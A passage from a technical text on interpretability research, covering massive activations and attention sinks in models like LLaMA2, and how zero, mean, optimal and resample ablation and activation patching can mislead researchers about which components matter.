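Before each attention block, the model normalizes every running state. In LLaMA2-7B, the two massive activations largely determine the divisor, as the 100 did in the earlier four-entry vector. With the means above and without the learned scale factors, normalization turns them into about 55 and −32 and shrinks an ordinary entry of 0.2 to 0.004. If both massive activations were 5% smaller, they would still become about 55 and −32, because the divisor would shrink with them. Normalization therefore removes most of their remaining variation, as long as they grow and shrink together.

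Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) report in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that the ratios between massive activations stay nearly fixed. In LLaMA2-7B, tokens with massive activations had nearly identical running states after the layer that creates these activations, even though their states had differed before it.

Nearly identical normalized states give nearly identical keys and values. In the 2024 experiments, most scores between ordinary tokens were negative, while tokens with massive activations received slightly positive scores and therefore most of the attention. Researchers use the term "attention sink" for a token that attracts attention regardless of its meaning.

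Suppose a sink has a score of 2 and four other tokens have scores of −2. The sink gets 93% of the weight, and the others share 7%. If a researcher zeroes the massive activations and the sink's score drops to −2, each token gets 20%. The other four now contribute 80% of the head's output, nearly 12 times as much as before. The constant activations carried no information about the text, but they controlled how much of the other tokens' information reached the head's output.

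Sun and colleagues split the attention output into the contribution from the sinks and the contribution from all other tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, the sinks' contribution was nearly the same at every position and across different texts, so it works like a fixed bias that the model adds to its running states. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, instead emphasize that attending to a sink can effectively switch a head off. The sink's value vector is often close to zero, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing.

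The attention weight on a sink can vary with the text even when the sink's activations are constant, because the weight also depends on the query at the position that attends to the sink. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the strength of attention sinks in the middle and late layers differed across 20,000 prompts. The attention weight can therefore carry information about the prompt. This information comes from the queries, but a researcher who recorded only attention weights could wrongly attribute it to the start token.

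### Removing the start token's constants

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also removed the vector that the first feed-forward block of LLaMA3 8B adds to the start token's running state. This vector is the same for every prompt, so removing it deletes no information about the prompt.

After the ablation, the start token's running state was at most twice as long as the other tokens' states, instead of a hundred or more times longer. In the affected layers, the share of sink heads, which give the start token at least 30% of their attention on average, fell from 85–100% to zero. Some other models build up massive activations in several stages, and in those the researchers had to ablate every stage to get the full effect.

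The ablation also raised the entropy of the running states from about 0.02 bits to between 0.4 and 0.5. This is a different entropy from the one that measures a node's information. It describes how evenly the states of all the tokens in one text are spread over different directions, and it is close to zero when a single direction dominates. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that one very long state is enough to cause this. Let M be the squared length of the start token's state, and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The share of the total squared length that lies along the dominant direction is then at least

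M / (M + R)

If the start token's state is 1,000 times as long as each of 99 others, this share is at least 99.99%, even if the 99 others point in different directions. The researchers describe the middle layers as compressed, but the low entropy doesn't imply that ordinary tokens carry less information there. In the same paper, they found that probes did best in those layers, which suggests that information about the text is still easy to read there.

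### Where the large values come from

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* tests each token in a model's vocabulary at the first position. In every model reported, more than 98% of tokens produced massive activations there, but they rarely did so at later positions. For LLaMA 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens did. Most of the exceptions were characters that rarely appeared in the training data. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention block applies the same linear map every time. This map steers almost any first token toward a direction that a later feed-forward block amplifies.

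The feed-forward blocks in these models amplify quadratically because they multiply two weighted sums of the same input. Doubling the part of the input along the direction they amplify makes the output about four times larger. One or two early blocks add the massive activations, the following layers carry them almost unchanged, and one or more late blocks cancel them by adding nearly equal values of the opposite sign.

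Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also traced the massive activations to a single early layer. One model they studied, Qwen3-4B, has no dedicated start token, but from that layer onward, the running state of the first word still pointed in nearly the same direction for different texts.

In the most recent account, *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) identify a single input to the feed-forward block that triggers massive activations. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it is input number 894. In one of their examples, this input was 8.8 for the first token and at most about 1 for the others, while the block's output reached roughly 400. To test the trigger, they fed the block random numbers. Moving the largest one to input 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to either of two other inputs did not.

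Mao and colleagues dispute the earlier explanation's assumption that the block's activation function leaves its inputs almost unchanged. They found this to be approximately true in only one of the six models they examined. Their own derivation gives quadratic growth without this assumption, so the disagreement is about how the block selects which products to pass on.

### Whether models need massive activations

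If a massive activation only supplies a fixed bias to attention, a model with another source of that bias should have no reason to develop one. Sun and colleagues tested this by training small GPT-2 models with an extra key k′ and value v′ in each head. Both are learned and do not depend on the text. The head's output becomes

output at k = Σ p_ki v_i + p′_k v′

where p′_k is the weight on the extra key, and all the weights together add up to 1. The model predicted text as well as a standard GPT-2 but developed no massive activations. Most of its attention went to the extra key instead.

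Three other modifications failed to prevent massive activations. One added a constant vector to each head's output, which supplies a bias but can't reduce the attention on other tokens. Another used an extra key and value fixed at zero, which can reduce that attention but adds no bias. The third gave the queries and keys an extra learned dimension. The small GPT-2 may therefore have needed both a learned bias and a way to reduce the attention on other tokens.

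Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, confirmed that the extra key and value reduced massive activations in GPT-2, although the model scored consistently lower on a test of commonsense reasoning. The extra key and value did not reduce them in a larger, LLaMA-style model with 1 billion parameters, where the largest activation was 1,512 with the addition and 1,416 without it.

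Other changes to the architecture have worked better. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports results for several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Its sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

| Version | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
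| Normalization replaced by a bounded function | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each attention head, controlled by the current state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |

The bounded function nearly eliminated massive activations but left the attention sinks in place, so sinks don't require massive activations. The gate removed most of both, which fits the idea that sinks serve to switch heads off. None of these changes worsened perplexity. When Owen and colleagues replaced normalization with a similar bounded function, average test accuracy fell from 50.3% to 49.9%. The drop disappeared when they also controlled the weights' variance during training.

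Zeroing the massive activations in a trained LLaMA2 model breaks it, but other models learn to predict text equally well without having any. The damage depends on how the particular network computes its output, as it did with the constant node h₁.

### Results from more models

Owen and colleagues repeated the zero and mean replacements in a wider range of models, this time with a start token. They calculated separate means for the first position and for later ones. Some of their WikiText perplexities are below.

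| Model | Unmodified | Set to zero | Set to mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| OLMo-7B-0724 | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Owen and colleagues found massive activations in 17 models. Zeroing them made WikiText perplexity at least ten times worse in nine models, but raised it by no more than about 11% in the other eight. They conclude that massive activations do not always act as indispensable biases. They found no reliable way to predict which models would be badly affected. The badly affected models tended to be those in which the activations rise steeply in the first layers, stay level and fall steeply at the end, but there were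 exceptions.

Some of the harmless cases may be due to incomplete removal. Owen and colleagues zeroed the activations only where they first appeared. Falcon-2-11B increases its massive activations in several steps, so later layers could have rebuilt them. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in other models that ablating a single stage can leave much of the effect in place. Zeroing the activations at every stage would show whether Falcon-2-11B can work without them.

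Partial removal can help slightly. Shi and colleagues masked the 10% of dimensions that normalization amplifies most in the first token's input to the attention blocks. This raised a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's scores on five tests by 0.09 to 0.85 percentage points without further training. The result fits the researchers' view that a sink is useful but limits how attention adapts to the text if it is too rigid.

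### Outlier dimensions

Two studies of outlier dimensions found that unusually large activations do carry information, so they are sometimes relevant as counterexamples. An outlier dimension has large values or weights across much of the network, whereas a massive activation is a single number at one position. Sun and colleagues checked for overlap in LLaMA2-7B and 13B, using an established definition of outlier dimensions based on how often a dimension has large values. They found 10 outlier dimensions in one model and 25 in the other, none of which contained massive activations.

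In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) studied two dimensions in BERT whose normalization weights are unusually large. They disabled these dimensions in every layer and tested the model on MNLI, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy fell from 84.5% to 58.4%, while disabling two random dimensions had no effect.

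The values in these two dimensions varied between tokens, and they correlated with how often each token occurs in BERT's training data much more strongly than the values in random dimensions did. This remained true when the researchers excluded the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. For one dimension, the correlation was strongest in the same middle layers where disabling it did the most damage. For the other, the correlation was strongest in the early layers, but disabling it hurt word prediction most in the final layers, so token frequency can't fully explain the damage.

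Puccetti and colleagues disabled a dimension by setting both its normalization weight and its normalization bias to zero. The weight multiplies a value that varies with the input, while the bias adds a fixed number. The damage therefore combines the loss of information with the effect of removing a constant offset, and we cannot tell how much each contributed without a mean ablation. Disabling the dimensions also removed BERT's tendency to attend to special tokens and punctuation, much as zeroing massive activations can remove attention sinks.

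*Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) measured information more directly. For each dimension of a model's sentence representations, it looked for a threshold that could answer the test questions using that dimension's value alone. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, BERT's largest outlier dimension did 22.26% worse than the full model, while the fifth largest did only 0.56% worse. BERT scores about 91% on this two-answer test in experiments by Puccetti and colleagues. At that accuracy, and with balanced answers, the fifth-largest dimension would carry at least half a bit of information about the correct answer.

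The same study found that a dimension's performance on its own correlated strongly with its variance. This agrees with the results for massive activations, since later layers would have difficulty reading an answer from a number that varies little relative to its size. As with any probe, though, good performance doesn't establish that the model itself used the information.

### Which cases are false positives

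| Case | Information about the input | Effect of zeroing | False positive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constants at a fixed start token on which later layers depend | 0 bits | Can be severe | Yes |
| Massive activations at a varying first word | Possibly some about the first word | Severe in LLaMA2 | Probably, but unmeasured |
| Massive activations at periods and other later tokens | Their location depends on the text | Not separated from the first token's | Not established |
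| Massive activations that a model can lose without harm | Little or none | Small | No |
| Outlier dimensions in BERT | Some, about word frequency or the task | Severe for the two that Puccetti and colleagues disabled | No |

Gemma-7B is probably the clearest natural example. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in it only when they included the start token, which suggests that the activations occur at that token and are therefore constant. Zeroing them raised WikiText perplexity from 6.40 to about 3 × 10²⁴, while setting them to their means left it at 6.40.

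When the first word varies, it is less certain that the activation carries little information, because a small relative spread doesn't guarantee this. In a common 16-bit number format, neighboring values around 2,500 are 2 apart, so an activation with a standard deviation of 141 could have an entropy of about 8 bits, enough to distinguish more than 200 first words. Mean ablation removes whatever information the activation carries and leaves LLaMA2's performance intact, so later layers don't seem to depend on that information. The activation may still identify the first word to some extent.

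Mean ablation of massive activations at periods is harmless, but it doesn't show whether the model uses their location, because Sun and colleagues replaced each value where it occurred. If the first period moves from the seventh token to the twelfth, the massive activation moves with it, so the activation at position 7 is huge for some texts and ordinary for others. It therefore carries information about punctuation, even if massive activations are always the same size. Testing whether the model uses that information would require moving the massive activation to a different token without changing its size.

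## The same component removed in several ways

Zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B destroys the model's predictions, while setting them to their means barely changes the predictions. Both experiments replace the same activations, so the difference must come from the replacement values. Researchers can make the same comparison for any component, even when they have no reason to suspect that it is constant.

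### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two sources of damage and illustrate them with a classifier that has two possible inputs, each with its own label. The classifier relies entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. If a researcher could delete that component's information without causing other damage, the classifier would give each label a probability of 50%. The loss, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact predictions, would be log 2, or 1 bit.

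If the researcher instead inserts the component's value for the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. Resample ablation inserts that value half the time, so its average loss is also infinite, and all of that loss beyond the first bit is spoofing.

Spoofing inserts a value that makes the network process one input as if it were another. The inserted value can also conflict with the values of other components, producing a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Later activations may then become incoherent.

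A constant node has no information to delete, so its ablation effect is entirely spoofing. For other components, the researcher needs a way to estimate how much of the effect is spoofing.

### The least damaging constant

Li and Janson start from the question of how well the network could have performed without the component. They leave the rest of the network unchanged and require a replacement value that doesn't depend on the input. For any constant a, let

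g(a) = average loss over all inputs when the component always outputs a

where the loss compares the network's predictions with those of the intact network. Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that makes g as small as possible.

A short proof shows that no other input-independent replacement does less damage. Suppose a researcher replaces the activation with a random value A, drawn without regard to the input. Whenever A happens to equal a, the inputs are still an ordinary sample of all inputs, so the average loss in those cases is g(a). The overall loss is therefore the average of g(A) over the draws, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value being averaged:

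E[g(A)] ≥ g(a*)

This covers resample ablation, and it covers zero and mean ablation as cases in which A always takes the same value.

The proof doesn't cover added noise, which is only a partial ablation. Li and Janson compared noise with a trained constant in GPT-2 XL, using prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The intact model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Adding strong noise to the embeddings of the subject ("Eiffel Tower") reduced this to 12.3%, while replacing them with the constant reduced it to 8.7%. The noise probably did less damage because it left some information about the subject.

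They then restored the original output of a few neighboring attention layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability came back. For the last token, the best group of five layers restored 42.6% after the constant replacement but 20.2% after noise. Groups centered on layers 15 to 23 restored an average of 1.7% after the constant replacement and 7.0% after noise, so noise made these layers look more important. The constant replacement showed a sharper contrast between layers, but this doesn't prove that it is more accurate, because the layers' true contributions are unknown.

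### What the excess measures

The excess is the difference between an ordinary ablation effect and the optimal one:

excess = Δ − Δ_opt

Both replacements remove all of the component's information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute the whole excess loss to spoofing. If the component feeds a weighted sum and the loss is the squared error, the mean is the best constant, and any other constant's excess loss is its offset effect. In a deeper network, the best constant could be far from the mean. Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. If the search stops short of the best constant, the measured excess is too small.

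The optimal effect can still include some spoofing. Removing all of it would require a constant that makes later layers respond as if they had no information from the component, and such a constant may not exist. Suppose a component selects one of three equally common answers, and every value it could take gives one answer a probability of 98% and the other two 1% each. With any constant, the network is right on a third of the inputs and confidently wrong on the rest, for an average loss of about 4.3 bits. A clean deletion would give each answer a probability of one third, for an average loss of about 1.4 bits, so about two-thirds of the optimal effect is spoofing.

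Li and Janson acknowledge a second limitation, which is that searching for a good constant may activate a mechanism the network didn't previously use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because a network would waste capacity by keeping many unused mechanisms.

### The indirect-object test

To measure the excess in practice, Li and Janson used sentences that name two people and stop just before naming the one who receives something from the other. If Mary is giving something to John, GPT-2 Small correctly predicts "John" as the next word. The researchers ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks separately, using several replacements for its output. As a benchmark, they also used the component's output on the same sentence with different names.

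| Replacement | Average ablation effect | Optimal effect as a share of this effect, median component | Rank correlation with the benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, 88.9% of the zero-ablation effect and 67% of the mean-ablation effect were excess. Mean ablation has no offset effect in a weighted sum, so its large excess suggests that removing the offset isn't enough in a real language model.

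The problem seems to be worse for the components that appear most important. The average optimal effect is 8.6% of the average mean-ablation effect, compared with 33.0% for the median component. A ratio of averages gives more weight to components with large effects, so the excess over the optimal effect must make up a larger share of those effects. The components at the top of a ranking, which researchers usually study, therefore have the most inflated effects.

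These results don't include the false positives at the start token. Li and Janson didn't zero the activations at that position because they are the same for every prompt. The excess under zero ablation therefore comes from the other positions, where activations can vary with the prompt.

A large excess also doesn't show that a component is constant, because an informative component can have a large excess if zero is a misleading value for it. A component with an optimal effect of zero may still carry information, since a redundant component may be just as easy to replace with a constant.

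The choice of replacement also affects how researchers judge circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that perform a task. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. Earlier researchers had worked out a circuit for the indirect-object task by hand. Under mean ablation, resample ablation and the different-names benchmark, Li and Janson found circuits with fewer connections and 84–85% lower loss than the handmade one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. They conclude that the handmade circuit probably contains most of the important components, and that spoofing by the ablated components had made it look worse than it was.

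### Values that contradict other nodes

A small network shows how both a mean and a resampled value can mislead. Nodes a and b are both +1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones, and the output score is

z = b − 5|a − b|

In the intact network, a always equals b, so the score equals b and every classification is correct. Node a is redundant because b already supplies the answer. Later layers penalize any disagreement between the two nodes.

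| Replacement for a | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 0, which is also its mean | 50% |
| Its value on a random input | 75% |
| +1 for every input | 100% |

Replacing a with its mean sets it to 0, a value that a never takes. This always differs from b by 1, which lowers every score by 5 and makes the network classify everything as negative. Resampling gives a value that a could have taken, but it disagrees with b half the time. When it does, the penalty is 10, which causes an error if b is +1.

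Setting a to +1 preserves accuracy because a then agrees with b on positive inputs, and the penalty on negative inputs only pushes their scores further below zero. But those scores fall from −1 to −11, so a loss based on probabilities would still change a lot.

The same kind of contradiction can occur in language models. Li and Janson point out that a token's representation usually contains information about the token and its neighbors. If the replacement comes from a sentence with a different structure, nearly every position receives information about the wrong words. In a task where the model completes a fixed sentence with a later year, the resampled prompts differ only in the subject and the year, and resampling did relatively little damage. The indirect-object prompts use several sentence structures, and resampling did relatively high damage there.

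Requiring every combination of activations to be realistic would rule out almost any intervention. The other nodes in a layer usually determine a node's value almost exactly, so changing one node creates a combination that would never occur naturally. Li and Janson therefore count a replacement as spoofing only if later layers treat it differently from the original value.

Replacing an activation with its mean can also fail to remove all the information. If a researcher averages each token position separately and only one prompt is long enough to reach the last position, the mean there is just that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoided this by combining all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

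Another remedy is to train the network with dropout so that later layers learn to treat zero as missing information. According to Li and Janson, zero ablation then measures deletion accurately. However, dropout also encourages nodes to duplicate one another's information, which makes the network's functions harder to locate.

The right replacement also depends on the purpose. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* gives deleting components completely as one option for shrinking a language model. An engineer who plans to do this needs to know the full zero-ablation effect, including any part caused by spoofing.

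### When zero and mean agree

Some experiments have found almost no difference between zero and mean ablation. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied 67 grammatical phenomena in English in seven language models. For each phenomenon, they compared pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and found the 1% of units whose activations differed most reliably between the two. A unit here is a single number in the model's running state after a particular layer. They then ablated these units and tested whether the model still gave the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability.

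In five of the models, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 across the 67 kinds of grammar. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL. The researchers report that the mean activations in the five models were only about 0.0001 or 0.00001 in size, whereas those in GPT-2 XL often differed significantly from zero.

Replacing an activation with 0 is practically the same intervention as replacing it with 0.0001, so the near-perfect correlations are weak evidence that the two methods generally agree. GPT-2 XL is more informative because the replacement values differ there, and the results differed too.

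The description is also unclear about whether the researchers replaced each unit's value with its own mean or with one mean for all the units in a model. A single mean would remove the offset only for units whose average happened to equal it. Mean ablation of a constant unit with a value of 5 could then have as large an offset effect as zero ablation.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also found close agreement between zero and mean ablation for whole circuits. The researchers ablated circuits of attention heads and feed-forward blocks in five models and measured accuracy on six tasks. The accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits of individual feed-forward nodes, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how the researchers selected the nodes.

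This doesn't contradict the results for the indirect-object task. Li and Janson found similar rankings under mean and resample ablation, even though the effects measured with each were mostly excess. A high correlation between two replacements shows only that they rank circuits similarly, and the effects measured with both could include a lot of spoofing.

### Random components of matched size

Removing any large enough set of components will damage a network, so a researcher can ablate random sets of the same size to judge whether a particular set is special. The results of Kryvosheieva and colleagues show how much this comparison depends on what replaces the ablated units and on how many are ablated.

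| Ablation | Accuracy lost, selected units | Accuracy lost, random units | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero, 0.5% of units | 5.34 points | 0.97 points | 4.37 points |
| Zero, 1% of units | 7.61 points | 1.68 points | 5.93 points |
| Zero, 5% of units | 15.17 points | 12.72 points | 2.45 points |
| Mean, 1% of units | 7.88 points | 5.82 points | 2.06 points |

Zero and mean ablation of the selected 1% of units give almost identical results. However, the extra damage compared with ablating random units falls from 5.93 points with zero ablation to 2.06 with mean ablation, because mean ablation of random units does more damage. Most of that increase probably comes from GPT-2 XL and Gemma, since the two replacements were nearly the same in the other five models. At 5% of units, random ablation causes most of the damage that selected ablation causes, so a large drop in accuracy provides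 little evidence about grammar.

A random set can also include false positives. Suppose a model has massive activations in two dimensions across 25 layers, giving 50 units that later layers depend on. A random 1% of all units has about a 39% chance of including at least one of them, and a random 5% has about a 92% chance. If the ablation covers the start token, a few draws could give very different results. The researcher needs many draws and should report the spread of the results as well as the average.

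The random set should also contain the same kinds of components as the circuit. A feed-forward block has many more parameters than an attention head, so comparing one with the other would be misleading. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* drew its controls from outside the circuit and matched both the number and the types of components. Zero-ablating circuits found by one automatic method reduced accuracy by an extra 56% of the model's original accuracy, compared with ablating these controls. For circuits found by a second method, the extra reduction was only 11%.

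The paper then compared each task's circuit with the circuits for the other five tasks. For the first method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. For the second, the difference was 5.4 points. Circuits made of individual feed-forward nodes were much more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points.

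A component that supplies a necessary constant to every task could easily pass the random control, but it should fail this test of specificity. An informative component that many tasks use would also fail. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components. Fourteen were feed-forward blocks, and one was an attention head that gave the start token 7.9 times as much attention as the rest of the prompt. That head's output may vary little with the text. Mean-ablating the head alone could help check this.

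Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, used a stricter version of the random control on GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete a repeated list of four words. Huang measured the effect of zeroing each of the 144 heads on 100 examples, selected the five heads with the largest effects, and tested them on 100 new examples. Testing on new examples prevents heads from looking important just because their effects happened to be large in the selection data.

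The study first corrected an error in an existing implementation. Attention heads produce separate results, which an output projection then mixes. The existing code zeroed a slice of the numbers after this mixing, so it removed parts of many heads instead of one whole head. The effects from the original and corrected versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and none of the top five heads were the same.

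With the correction, zeroing one of the selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 on the new examples. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029, and 1,000 sets from the same layers as the selected heads, which averaged 0.051. None of the random sets reached 0.412.

The evidence that the heads were specific to copying was weaker. Zeroing them damaged copying more than arithmetic, but 7.8% of random sets would be expected to show at least as large a difference. In a larger repetition with 500 examples, this share rose to 27.4%.

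Neither control rules out a false positive, because Huang used only zero ablation. If later layers relied on a constant output from one of the selected heads, zeroing that head could easily do more damage than zeroing random heads. Similarly, zeroing the nearly constant massive activations in LLaMA2-7B did more damage than zeroing median-sized activations, and only the mean replacement showed that the damage came from removing their offset.

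### Accuracy near its floor and ceiling

Accuracy changes only when a right answer becomes wrong or a wrong one becomes right. GPT-2 Small got 99.5% of Huang's copying examples right. The average log-probability of the right word was −0.83, or a probability of about 44%. Lowering the log-probability by 0.412 would reduce that to about 29%. If every other word stayed below 29%, the answer would still be right and accuracy wouldn't change.

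On arithmetic, the model got 0% right, so accuracy could not fall further. The average log-probability of the right answer was −7.44, a probability of about 0.06%, and could still rise or fall. A researcher who used accuracy would have concluded that no head affected the arithmetic task, and might then have wrongly called the copying heads specific to copying.

Researchers therefore need a continuous measure, such as the log-probability of the right answer or the divergence from the intact model's predictions. These two can disagree when an ablation makes the model more confident in the right answer. The log-probability improves, but the divergence counts the ablation as damage because it increases with any change from the intact model's predictions.

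A continuous measure doesn't separate deletion from spoofing, and it can exaggerate a false positive. In the network z = 2h₁ + h₂ − 10, zero ablation makes the constant node h₁ look as important as h₂ when measured by accuracy, but far more important when measured by the change in the score.

### Several strengths of perturbation

Zero and mean ablation each test a single value, which may be close to a node's usual activation or far outside its range. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose measuring all replacements on a common scale. They take pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. Let a(x) be a node's activation on one statement, a(x′) its activation on the other, and m the midpoint between them. Replacing the activation with v is then a dose of

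λ = 2(m − v) / [a(x′) − a(x)]

A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 gives it the other statement's value.

Suppose a node's activation is 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. On the true statement, zero ablation moves the activation from 2 above the midpoint to 4 below it. This is a dose of −2, and it overshoots the false statement's value. On the false statement, zero ablation moves the activation from 2 below the midpoint to 4 below it. This is a dose of +2, which doubles the node's usual signal that the statement is false. Removing the signal from both statements requires setting the node to 4 instead of zero.

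The nodes from the earlier examples give very different doses. Node h₃ is 5.001 for positive inputs and 4.999 for negative ones. The other nodes are the same as before.

| Node | Values on the pair | Dose under mean ablation | Dose under zero ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h₂ | +1 and −1 | 0 | 0 |
| The node above | 6 and 2 | 0 | −2 or +2 |
| h₃ | 5.001 and 4.999 | 0 | −5,000 or +5,000 |
| h₁ | 5 and 5 | Undefined | Undefined |

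The dose is undefined for h₁ because the formula divides by the difference between the two values, which is zero. A researcher can calculate these doses from recorded activations before ablating anything. A very large or undefined dose is a warning that the ablation effect may be mostly offset. It doesn't show that the node is uninformative, since h₃ carries a full bit.

Ahmad and colleagues tested eight doses between +1 and −7 in four language models judging whether statements were true. In each model, they changed one or two nodes that together accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. They measured the contributions of later nodes and directions to the verdict at each dose. Between −1 and +1, the contributions changed almost linearly. Lines fitted to the doses −1, 0 and +1 predicted the contributions at −½ and +½ with a typical error of 9% of each contribution's range. Beyond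 −1, the response leveled off, so an extreme dose would give a poor estimate of how the model responds to ordinary changes.

The scale depends on suitable pairs of inputs. If a node varies with something other than the truth of the statement, it may have the same value for both inputs in every pair and still carry information. The experiments also changed nodes that strongly affected the verdict, so they don't show that changing nearly constant nodes produces a similar response.

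For a suspected false positive, the ablation strengths should be based on the values that the node takes across the dataset, because equal steps toward zero would be misleading. Moving h₁ slightly more than 10% of the way to zero already reduces accuracy to 50%, while h₂ has to move all the way to zero to have the same effect. Relative to their usual values, however, h₂ matters more, because it can determine the answer within its usual range, whereas h₁ changes nothing until it leaves the only value it usually takes.

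The standard deviation can also be a poor guide to the range of a node's values. The rare detector from earlier, which is on for one input in 1,000, has a standard deviation of about 0.03. Its "on" value is therefore more than 31 standard deviations above its mean, and a test limited to two standard deviations would miss it.

Zero is about 18 standard deviations below the mean of the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B. Setting this activation to its mean and to zero does not show whether the model fails just outside the activation's usual range or only near zero. Setting it to its lowest and highest recorded values, and then to several values closer to zero, would show which.

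## Values transplanted from another input

Replacing a node's activation with a constant can damage the output, but the damage doesn't show what information the activation carried. Researchers can look for that information more directly with activation patching, which some of them call an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, insert an activation recorded on another, and check whether the output moves toward the answer for that other input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the procedure with a language model that knows where famous landmarks are:

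1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and record the activation of one component.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the recorded one.
3. Check whether the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

The Eiffel Tower prompt is the donor, and the Colosseum prompt is the recipient. If the model answers "Paris" to the Colosseum prompt, the component probably helps it recall locations.

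### Following the donor

This test does not flag a constant node, because the node has the same activation for the donor and the recipient. The table shows this for the network z = 2h₁ + h₂ − 10, in which h₁ is always 5 and h₂ determines the label. Every donor has the opposite label from its recipient. The last two rows show zero ablation for comparison.

| Intervention | Output matches the recipient's label | Output matches the opposite label |
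| --- | --- | --- |
| Transplant h₁ | 100% | 0% |
| Transplant h₂ | 0% | 100% |
| Set h₁ to zero | 50% | 50% |
| Set h₂ to zero | 50% | 50% |

If the network had only lost the information in h₂, it would still be right half the time by chance. For it to be wrong every time, h₂ must hold a value that indicates the opposite label. A shift toward the donor's answer is therefore stronger evidence that a node carries information than a drop in accuracy is, because almost any fault can lower accuracy but few produce another input's answer.

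When a network has only two possible answers, damage to it can still look like a shift toward the donor's answer. Setting h₁ to zero makes the network classify every positive input as negative, which is also what a transplant from a negative donor should do. But zeroing h₁ never turns a negative answer into a positive one, so transplanting in both directions can distinguish damage from a real shift. Having more possible answers also helps, because a damaged ten-digit classifier that chose wrong digits at random would match the donor's digit only one time in nine.

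The result of a transplant depends on which two inputs are used. In the exclusive-or pair, transplanting A from (1, 0) into (0, 0) changes the output from 0 to 1, which is the donor's answer. Transplanting A from (1, 1) into (0, 0) also produces a 1, even though both inputs have the label 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, advises that patching is most informative when the two inputs differ in a controlled way.

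Suitable pairs of inputs can be hard to find. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studied language models that browse websites and sometimes hallucinate page elements. To create a contrasting run, the researchers removed the action the model had chosen, but this led to a hallucination only 38% of the time. One step later, the original and altered runs chose the same action in just 28.1% of cases, and their pages had a word overlap of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers concluded that swapping activations between the runs is no longer meaningful from the following step onward.

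### Donor values can mislead

Transplanting a value works well for detecting information, but it is a poor measure of how much worse the network would perform without that information. In the table above, transplanting h₂ lowers accuracy by 100 percentage points, and half of that drop is due to spoofing.

A transplant can also remove too little information. Li and Janson class a transplant as a partial ablation when the researcher matches the donor input to the recipient, because the inserted value then still depends on the recipient. For example, if the two inputs are sentences that differ only in their names, the transplanted activation still contains correct information about the sentence structure.

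Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, chose donor values over zeros for their main experiments because zeros lie outside the natural range of activations. They acknowledge that donor values, though within that range, inject alternative information and should change the answer if the node matters.

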